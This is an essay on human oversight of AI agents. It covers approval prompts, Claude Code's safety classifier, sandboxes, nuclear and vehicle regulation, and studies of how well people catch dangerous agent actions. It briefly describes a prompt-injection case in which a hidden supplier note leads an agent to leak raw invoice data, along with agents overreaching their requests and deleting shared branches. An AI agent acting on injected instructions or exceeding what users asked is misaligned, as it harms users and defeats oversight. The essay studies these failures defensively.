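A run of refusals is more informative than a single one. If false blocks occurred at random, there would be about one chance in 16 million of any given three consecutive actions all being falsely blocked, so a streak almost certainly has a common cause. The agent may be pushing towards something harmful, but Anthropic says the usual explanation is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. In either case, a person should review the blocked actions.

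### Someone has to write the rules

Software enforcement still needs some diligence from designers, because software can only enforce a rule that someone has written. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats little beyond the current project and its repository as trusted. A company that wants its agents to use other internal systems has to describe them in the settings, and mistakes there can be serious. An administrator who adds a rule to a section of the settings but leaves out one placeholder word discards Anthropic's built-in rules for that section, which may include the one against unrequested changes to live systems.

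Software also applies a faulty rule as consistently as a good one. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank during a trial. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. Simulated tests exposed the mistake. Without them, the software would have kept applying the rule to every customer.

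A vendor can write most of the rules once for everybody. Claude Code came with more than twenty blocking rules in March 2026, and later versions added many more, including rules against disabling security tests and merging unapproved code. Users received all these rules without doing anything.

AI models can also draft rules, but the drafts need checking. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules from examples and safety guidelines. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs. For the robot, nearly all the actions they blocked were unsafe, but they let through 29% of unsafe actions. For a self-driving car, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the researchers' own rules prevented them in all eight. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still lack facts that only the organisation knows, such as why the shop chose $200.

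*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make errors when they write Progent policies by hand, even with tools that check them, and that automatic drafting depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The comparison of old and new policies partly answers the second criticism, because a misled model can't add permissions by itself, but it doesn't help if the first policy is too broad.

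### Rules about intent

Some limits are hard to write down. When o1 had to turn a guideline about unsafe pouring into a rule, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A rule for the branch deletion is even harder to write, because the command is correct if the user meant the shared branches and a serious mistake if not, and the command itself doesn't show what the user meant.

The classifier is meant to judge whether the user has agreed to a dangerous action, and this is where it fails most. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, or had made a general request that didn't cover the dangerous step. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

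Human employees face the same vague instructions, but they have other reasons to hold back. Shajari lists professional judgment, supervision and the fear of losing a job, and argues that many of these have no simple equivalent for software. He also warns that writing a requirement into a policy doesn't guarantee compliance if the system can't observe it. "Treat customers fairly" would be such a requirement for the refund agent.

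Permissions also cannot prevent a bad choice among allowed actions. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that steer an agent towards one seller's product, because the agent is permitted to buy any of the products.

Supporters can reply that a scheme doesn't have to formalise everything. Fixed rules can cover amounts, recipients and destinations, while a classifier or a person handles the rest. A Claude Code user who worries about shared branches can require a prompt before every change to the server, and the classifier can't skip that prompt. This answer is good for actions that are easy to recognise, but each such rule brings back prompts, including many for harmless changes.

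### Sandboxes need configuring

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the agent or the user intended. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Codex's sandbox may fail to run inside some containers, the sealed environments in which many companies run software. In that case, OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and giving the agent full access within it. A malicious project could then steal anything stored in the container, including passwords.

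The 9,280 contained actions in OpenAI's snapshot suggest that a sandbox can handle most routine work once someone has set it up. But OpenAI built the tool, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the work and the configuration. They also found that some staff had written very broad exceptions to avoid the prompts, so a sandbox that doesn't suit the work may protect much less than its default settings would.

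### A division of work that depends on probability

The older methods specified exactly who did what. At step 5 of the undersea scale, for example, the computer never acted without approval. With a classifier, whether an action runs depends on a model's judgment, so a company can say only that its agent will probably not delete shared branches. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Their testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

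Instructions given in conversation are especially easy to lose. If a user tells Claude Code not to upload anything before a review, the classifier treats this as a limit. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, and the limit can disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs certainty set a fixed rule instead.

One reply is that human approval was never certain either, and in Anthropic's test the classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. A company can also rerun the same 10,000 recorded actions through a classifier after every change to check whether its error rates have risen.

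A classifier is therefore a reasonable substitute for routine prompts, but not for a limit that must always apply. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The online shop could let a classifier judge whether a customer's complaint justifies a refund, but it should keep the $200 limit as a fixed rule on the payment tool. If it put the limit in the classifier's instructions instead, some larger refunds would eventually go out without approval.

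## The case that law and licensing change the outcome

Software enforces only the rules someone has written, so the online shop could still run its refund agent without a limit. Supporters of regulation want a legal duty to fill that gap. They expect organisations to divide work between people and machines carefully when a regulator will examine the result and can refuse permission to operate.

A requirement alone does not make designers allocate functions systematically. The US Department of Defense required function allocation, yet BioTechnology, Inc. could not find a system whose designers had done it that way. Nuclear power is a better test of the argument, because the regulator reads the analysis and must approve a plant before it can run.

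### What a nuclear applicant has to show

Rules adopted after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident require applicants to submit a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles before they commit to making the control panels, while changes are still fairly cheap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its criteria for judging this work in NUREG-0711, a guide for its reviewers whose third revision dates from 2012.

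Function allocation is one of twelve subjects in the guide. The applicant should:

- use a structured, documented method, and keep the analysis current until decommissioning;
- break the plant's goals down into functions, systems and components, and explain any change from earlier plants;
- identify, for each main function, when the plant needs it and which readings show that it is working;
- choose a level of automation and give the technical basis for it;
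- take account of people's duties to monitor automatic equipment, notice failures and take over;
- check that the functions assigned to people add up to a manageable role.

The guide names five levels: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and fully automatic. Under operation by consent, the automation takes over a function at the direction of an operator, who supervises it closely. Under operation by exception, the automation runs the function alone except in predefined situations that require a person. Each function gets its own level, which avoids the Defense Science Board's main objection to placing a whole system on one scale.

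Applicants have a lot of freedom in justifying a level. A single factor can be enough, and it can be cost or existing practice as well as human or machine abilities. An applicant could keep most of the allocation from an earlier plant, explain that it had worked well, and never use anything like the 26-step method of 1983. That may be sensible engineering, but having to give a reason is a much lighter duty than having to follow a method.

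A newer set of rules, 10 CFR Part 53, puts function allocation into the regulation itself. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* covers everyone who applies for or holds an operating licence under Part 53, and states that a function allocation "must be provided". The applicant must describe how the design assigns safety functions to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, or inherent characteristics, such as a nuclear reaction that slows down as the reactor gets hotter. The older methods dealt badly with passive and inherent features.

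Part 53 also bases staffing requirements on how much a plant depends on its operators. If safety depends partly on their actions, the applicant must use human factors analyses to show that its staffing is sufficient. A plant that can handle accidents without its operators still needs enough of them to monitor the reactor continuously, but this section does not require the same analyses. In both cases, the NRC must approve the staffing plan, and operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work.

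The NRC finalised Part 53 in March 2026, well ahead of a legal deadline at the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Applicants can still use the two older, more prescriptive routes, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. The rule may also change again. On 1 July the NRC (2026) proposed another broad revision of its licensing rules, which Power Magazine describes as 17 measures across eight parts of the regulations, including Part 53.

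Like the United States, Britain reviews this work. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a guide for inspectors who judge how a design balances functions between people and technology.

### Doubts among the regulator's own staff

NRC staff have themselves questioned the basis of these reviews. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, they trace the NUREG-0711 criteria mainly to a 1983 literature review and find it increasingly unclear whether the approaches described there suit modern digital control rooms.

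The older methods tend to assign each function to either a person or a machine, but a computerised procedure system may gather and evaluate information automatically and still need a person to oversee it. Adaptive automation is even harder to divide this way, because how much it does changes with conditions or the operator's workload. An earlier assessment found the NRC's guidance good enough for reviewing how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, but not for reviewing what triggers a change or how the operators' roles shift.

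A new reactor design that cools itself may need no action from operators in an accident, but a maintenance worker who leaves a valve closed can still disable the cooling. A traditional allocation would record only that nobody has to act. In a paper the staff discuss, Green and colleagues suggest that reviewers of such designs should test how well the plant withstands human failures.

This objection is more about how well the allocation is done than whether anyone does it, and the NRC could update its criteria without weakening the duty. The staff also acknowledge that some of the older approaches may be independent of technology and still sound. But a licence is weaker evidence when it rests on dated criteria. A regulator with the same criteria would struggle with Weber and Taneja's scheme, in which an agent gains and loses independence, because it would most need to examine the conditions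 for those changes.

### Real decisions or completed records

Licence reviews give some evidence on whether applicants allocate functions or only document that they have. Two of these reviews concern small reactors designed by the US company NuScale.

NuScale's earlier design would let six licensed operators run up to 12 reactors from one control room. Because it relies on automation more than existing plants do, the NRC's staff paid special attention to how tasks were allocated between operators and automation. Their final evaluation, an August 2020 chapter titled *Human Factors Engineering*, shows that NuScale's experts considered the tasks and selected a suitable allocation for each, and that the company kept the results in a database. Its policy was to automate routine and error-prone tasks and to use interlocks to stop operators from taking certain undesired actions.

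The reviewers inspected this database in 2018 and found its entries complete and consistent with NuScale's method. They also considered tests of the proposed crew, which gave preliminary evidence that the automation kept high workloads manageable. This looks like the systematic allocation that BioTechnology, Inc. could not find in any defence project.

Other details suggest that the reviewers sometimes checked records more than decisions. They concluded that NuScale had adequately considered a sample of known problems with small reactors because the database contained completed entries for them. A completed entry shows that someone dealt with the problem, but the answer may still be poor. Earlier, the NRC had 23 open items on human factors, and NuScale resolved all of them by submitting more information. The reviewers clearly didn't accept the first version of the application, but we can't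 tell from the count whether any function moved from a person to a machine or back.

NuScale had also settled much of the division of work before the analysis began. It listed a high degree of automation among the assumptions of its human factors programme and started from a crew of six. Pulliam and colleagues had complained of the same pattern in 1983. Licensing made NuScale examine and test its choice, but didn't make the company begin the analysis with the division undecided.

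For its newer design, the US460, NuScale filed a plan for function allocation instead of finished results. NUREG-0711 allows this, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan* (2014) is a similar document for another reactor. The NRC's US460 evaluation, also titled *Human Factors Engineering*, accepted NuScale's plan based on an application from October 2023. NuScale had built on the database from its earlier design, which the reviewers inspected again. The final results are due before fuel loading, and the evaluation says only that staff "may review" them.

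The control room must pass a separate test made up of set scenarios, and the licence holder must correct any failure. The plant can't operate until the Commission finds that it has met all criteria of this kind. The test could expose a bad allocation of functions, such as one that gives operators too much to do at once. But by then the plant may be largely built, and moving a function from a person to a machine would be expensive.

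The law had its clearest effect on staffing. The general rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would mean six at a US460 plant, and they give no staffing figures for more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale wanted fewer people, so a future owner will need an exemption, and NuScale ran performance tests of its staffing plan to justify one. The fixed legal default led NuScale to collect evidence about how people perform in the proposed system. Designers using the older methods seldom had such evidence.

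### Plants that already exist

The duty is harder to apply when an owner upgrades an old plant. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, points out that the guidance is meant for designs that start from scratch. The owner of an existing plant usually buys a commercial control system with few configuration options. The guidance also concentrates on safety and gives little help with the equipment that generates power, where owners hope to save money. Kovesdi found few public examples of function allocation as the 1983 method describes it, although companies may have done unpublished work.

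*Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes one public example, a project by Constellation Energy, which owns nuclear plants, and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The project allocated functions for a new digital control system that changed the plant's levels of automation. The team held a workshop based on operating scenarios, with a guide for expert observers and standard questionnaires on workload and situation awareness. The Department of Energy paid for the research, and the laboratory was demonstrating its own method. The project therefore shows that a working plant can do this, but not that owners would do it for a licence alone.

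The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) credits the NRC's rules with ensuring that nuclear plant designers address human factors, and it wants the existing rules kept as a minimum. Its members do human factors work, so they have an interest in the rules. Still, the NuScale reviews support the society's view to a fair degree.

Human factors reviews may become lighter for some new plants. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024) is draft guidance on fitting each review to the plant. What appears to be a later NRC version has a section on the risks of leaving an activity out of the review. A simple reactor may well need less scrutiny, but lighter reviews give companies more reason to argue that their plants are safe without people, so the NRC needs to test that argument carefully.

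### Driving automation and the line at level 3

Car makers have had the opposite incentive, to argue that their systems do depend on people. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its J3016 scale of driving automation in 2014. The scale runs from level 0, with no sustained automation, to level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could.

The most important legal line is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and respond to hazards. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person has to take over when it signals. J3016 is a voluntary standard for terminology, but lawmakers have borrowed its levels. California's regulations, for example, define an autonomous vehicle as one at levels 3 to 5.

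| | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, all the time | The system, while it is driving |
| Autonomous-vehicle permit in California | Not needed | Needed for testing, and again for public use |
| Crash reports under a federal order of 2021 | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many lesser ones |

A car's automation level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on how well it drives. Two cars might handle a busy junction equally well and still have different levels because only one maker expects the driver to supervise. A maker that declares level 2 avoids the permits a higher level would require and can argue after a crash that the driver was responsible.

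Tesla's dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles shows how a system's classification can determine whether a company needs a permit. In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told the department that the city-driving feature of the company's "Full Self-Driving" package was a level 2 system because the driver had to supervise it. That classification allowed Tesla to let customers use the feature on public roads without an autonomous-vehicle permit. In January 2022 the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering its acceptance of that classification.

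The department then brought a case about Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it ruled that Tesla had misled customers with the name "Autopilot" and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its marketing there and would avoid the suspension. The case changed what Tesla could call its product, but it didn't settle whether a system that drives most of a journey by itself should stay at level 2 because the instructions tell the driver to pay attention.

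Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it decides that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. This makes it harder for a company to claim a high level of automation than California's definition does, but it can still avoid the process by telling drivers to supervise.

Autonomy levels for agents have the same weakness, because Feng and colleagues also define autonomy by what the developer intends. A vendor could classify its agent as approver-level because it has approval prompts, even if most users accept them without reading. If the law imposed heavier duties on observer-level agents, many vendors would probably add an approval prompt to avoid those duties.

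### Rules for AI agents at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act is the most important law in this area that deals directly with human oversight. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems that do listed kinds of work, such as selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping to run critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the online shop's refund agent and most coding agents would not.

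Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
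- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, but the Act has no scale of autonomy. It also prescribes hardly any checkpoints. The main one is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

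A provider therefore has to decide for itself which actions need approval. Safin and Balta find that governance research identifies the legal constraints but doesn't specify which combinations of autonomy and agency would satisfy them. They also cite work on public bodies whose oversight relies on occasional approvals by separate compliance units, an arrangement poorly suited to an agent that works continuously across departments.

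In most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance before selling the system. National authorities can later investigate, order changes and impose fines. Unless a listed system profiles people, its provider can conclude that it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion but needs no prior approval. Providers therefore have an incentive to classify their systems as lower-risk, similar to the one car makers have.

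Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, there will be no enforcement record to study for some time.

AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House accord of September 2026. The accord comes with deadlines for hiring outside auditors and for minimum standards of internal control. Those standards could include rules on what agents may do alone, but the deadlines concern how the companies organise their safety work.

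Official guidance is more specific about agents but has less force. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as an irreversible one, and check whether the human oversight works. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Under it, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. NIST began separate work on standards for agents in early 2026.

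| | Autonomy levels | Human checkpoints | Technical enforcement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Mentions autonomy but has no scale | Two people for some biometric matches | A way to stop the system | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
| White House accord deadlines | None | None | Internal controls, with standards still to come | Auditors whom the companies hire |
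| Singapore's framework | No compulsory scale | Yes, for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Limits on tools and access | The organisation itself |
| NIST's 2023 framework | None | None prescribed | None prescribed | The organisation itself |

None of these lets a regulator examine the division of work before operation and reject it, as the NRC can. The supporters' argument therefore remains largely untested for agents. A company that follows Singapore's advice may end up with a better scheme than one that satisfies Article 14, but the advice is voluntary, as the Fitts list's successors were, and designers left those unused.

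### Conditions for an effective duty

The contrast between the defence projects and NuScale suggests that someone outside the design team must be able to refuse approval. NuScale had a strong reason to answer the NRC's questions because nobody could operate its reactors without the NRC's approval. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would need similar backing from a law or a large customer. Under a voluntary accord, a company can keep its agents running even if an auditor criticises its controls.

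A classification also needs consequences, or people will treat it as just a label. But once a classification has consequences, companies will look for the least burdensome category. A reactor designer gains by showing that its plant doesn't need people, while a car maker gains by declaring that its system needs a person. The NRC can demand tests before it accepts a smaller crew, whereas California relied heavily on the manufacturer's description of its system. Like the NRC, a regulator of AI agents would have to test whether the person named as overseer can do the job.

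Regulators can't rely solely on approval before release for agents, because agents change too quickly. The NRC audited NuScale's staffing tests in 2016 and issued its final evaluation of the design four years later. Anthropic took only months to replace most of Claude Code's human checkpoints with a classifier. A regulator that approved each version at the NRC's pace would be evaluating versions that people no longer used.

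Evidence from operation would help close that gap. Under NUREG-0711, the allocation should stay current throughout a plant's life, and Part 53 requires a programme for learning from operating experience. The federal order on car crashes is perhaps the most useful model, because it covered level 2 systems as well as automated ones. A maker could avoid a permit by classifying its system at a low level, but it still had to report serious crashes. A similar rule for agents would require the online shop to report large mistaken refunds whether or not an employee had approved them.

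## Whether people examine what they are asked to approve

A law or software can make an agent wait for a person's approval, but it can't ensure that the person examines the request. A checkpoint is useful only if people refuse the requests they should refuse. If the online shop's employee approves every refund above $200 without looking, the limit only delays those refunds.

Agent developers rely heavily on people to examine what they are asked to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the major agent platforms independently arrived at checkpoints before consequential actions. It also warns that approval of every action is "already showing strain".

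### Security warnings and drug alerts

People were ignoring computer warnings long before AI agents began to ask for permission. Using brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment, researchers at Brigham Young University found that people responded less to warnings as they saw more of them, an effect called habituation. In the field experiment, users followed ordinary warnings much less often by the end of three weeks. Slight changes to a warning's appearance raised the rate at which people followed it by 20 percent, BYU News reported in 2018.

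More data is available from medical software, which records what clinicians do with each alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when clinicians order drugs. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study, but reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A high override rate, like a high approval rate for an agent's prompts, therefore doesn't prove inattention.

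Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. Yet when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance of them did not decline over the following months, though it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them.

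These results suggest different remedies. A designer can change a prompt's appearance if people ignore it because it looks familiar, but has to remove some prompts if people ignore them because there are too many and most contain nothing new. Both explanations could be true, and six reminders are too few to rule out habituation.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that the policies assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, but the evidence he reviewed suggests that most people do this poorly. He argued that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a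 form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is open to the same objection, since a provider can build every control it requires and the overseer may still be inattentive. But much of the research on overseeing algorithms concerns software that scores people, for example by their risk of committing a crime, and an official may have no way to tell that a score is wrong. A dangerous command is often easier to recognise, because the danger is visible in the approval prompt. Overseeing an agent by approving its actions should therefore be relatively easy, at least for people who understand the commands.

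### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published a large test of this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked which of these commands auto mode's classifier would block.

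The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

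The classifier alone missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 110 would still have got through, or 10.4%. Adding the tester's approval would have stopped six more dangerous commands in 1,053 sessions, but the tester would have had to answer every prompt in all of them.

The person adds so little partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. On this evidence, people were worse at catching the commands the classifier missed, which is where a second reviewer is most useful.

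Letting a person overrule the classifier through an ordinary prompt would also be risky. At the testers' approval rates, people would approve 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier marked for blocking. They might do much better if the prompt explained why the classifier had marked the command, an explanation the testers never saw.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall may reflect fatigue or a difference between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few prompts.

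People probably check what they approve more carefully at work than they did in this test. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose and less reason to learn what was valuable in the project. Some may have reasonably assumed that a command could do no real harm in a test environment.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no rate of false refusals for either side. It also doesn't publish the list of dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they closely matched the classifier's rules. The company was choosing a default at the time and had a commercial interest in the result. In the same announcement, it says that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

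These are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the true rate for programmers at work, but weaker reasons to doubt that the classifier does better than a typical user. To match the classifier, users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

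A careful reviewer may still be useful. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, but few people seem to check that carefully.

### Experiments in which people caught more

Independent researchers have since run smaller experiments on approval, and their participants did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve every action refused 59.6% of these seven. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88%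 allowed and which was hardly a mistake to approve. Excluding that call, they refused about 68%.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the approval request shows that the report contains the raw data.

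Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

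Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. In the invoice example, the last display stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. That arrangement may have helped further, but the evidence is thin. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval: a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). It also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

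People caught between 14% and 76% of harmful requests, depending on the experiment and the display. Green's claim that people can't do the job is too strong for this kind of approval, but his demand for evidence looks well justified.

However, the higher rates probably overstate how carefully people usually check requests. Between a third and a half of the requests in these two experiments were harmful, and someone who keeps seeing harmful requests has a reason to keep checking. A programmer may answer hundreds of prompts before a dangerous one appears. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary work in that respect, though its testers had less at stake. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues are better evidence about what improves a checkpoint than about how vigilant people usually are.

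Yan's other results suggest that showing people fewer prompts does not solve the problem. For one group, a model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participants. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40.3% among those who answered all 18 prompts. Another group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

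This shows that people will approve a questionable action even when they see only eighteen prompts, which is too few to tire anyone much. Cutting hundreds of prompts to ten could still help by reducing fatigue.

### What developers report about themselves

Surveys can show how people handle prompts in their own work, but they rely on memory. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, so many users already give riskier requests more attention.

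*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The rate was not significantly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). This gap in review is serious because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

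Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives companies little reason to expect that a training course on the risks will fix careless approval.

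Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Plans and single commands

Anthropic's own figures are the best sign that people do examine some requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, a rejection rate 13 times as high.

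Someone approving plans by reflex would not reject four in ten. A plan usually comes before the work begins and describes, in ordinary language, what the user wants done. A prompt to approve a single command interrupts the work and may require technical knowledge to understand.

But the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, and many users probably wanted a different approach or a smaller change. Plans are also more likely than single commands to contain something worth changing, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject plans more often. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but nobody has yet tested how many users notice dangerous steps planted in them.

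*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that plausible-looking plans could easily lead users to misplace their trust. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when people reviewed completed work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

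Their studies also show that a clearer display may achieve little. In the first, 12 people used a web agent that listed all its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a new display and tested it with another 12 people, who found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The samples are small, but a company could easily be misled if it judges a new approval screen by its users' confidence.

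When and how often an agent asks for approval may matter as much as how the request looks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people watch recordings of a web agent on shopping and social media sites that contained manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it had done. At other times they tended to accept its choices unless something unexpected happened. Even careful participants often looked only at the item the agent had picked, not the alternatives.

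### Where to put the checkpoints

This evidence favours a small number of checkpoints, placed where a person can understand the decision and a mistake would be hard to undo.

One reason to keep the number of prompts small is the time they take. With the most effective display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about 33 seconds per decision. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend 55 minutes on approvals, and very few would keep that up. Five prompts would take less than three minutes with the same care. An informative prompt is therefore practical only if the vendor first has software handle most of the routine ones.

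A plan is a good checkpoint because the user can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. In the branch deletion, the agent could have proposed deleting certain branches from the shared server, and a user who meant only the local ones would have had a fair chance of noticing. But the plan has to specify the shared server. A plan to "remove old branches" would repeat the user's vague request, and the user would naturally agree.

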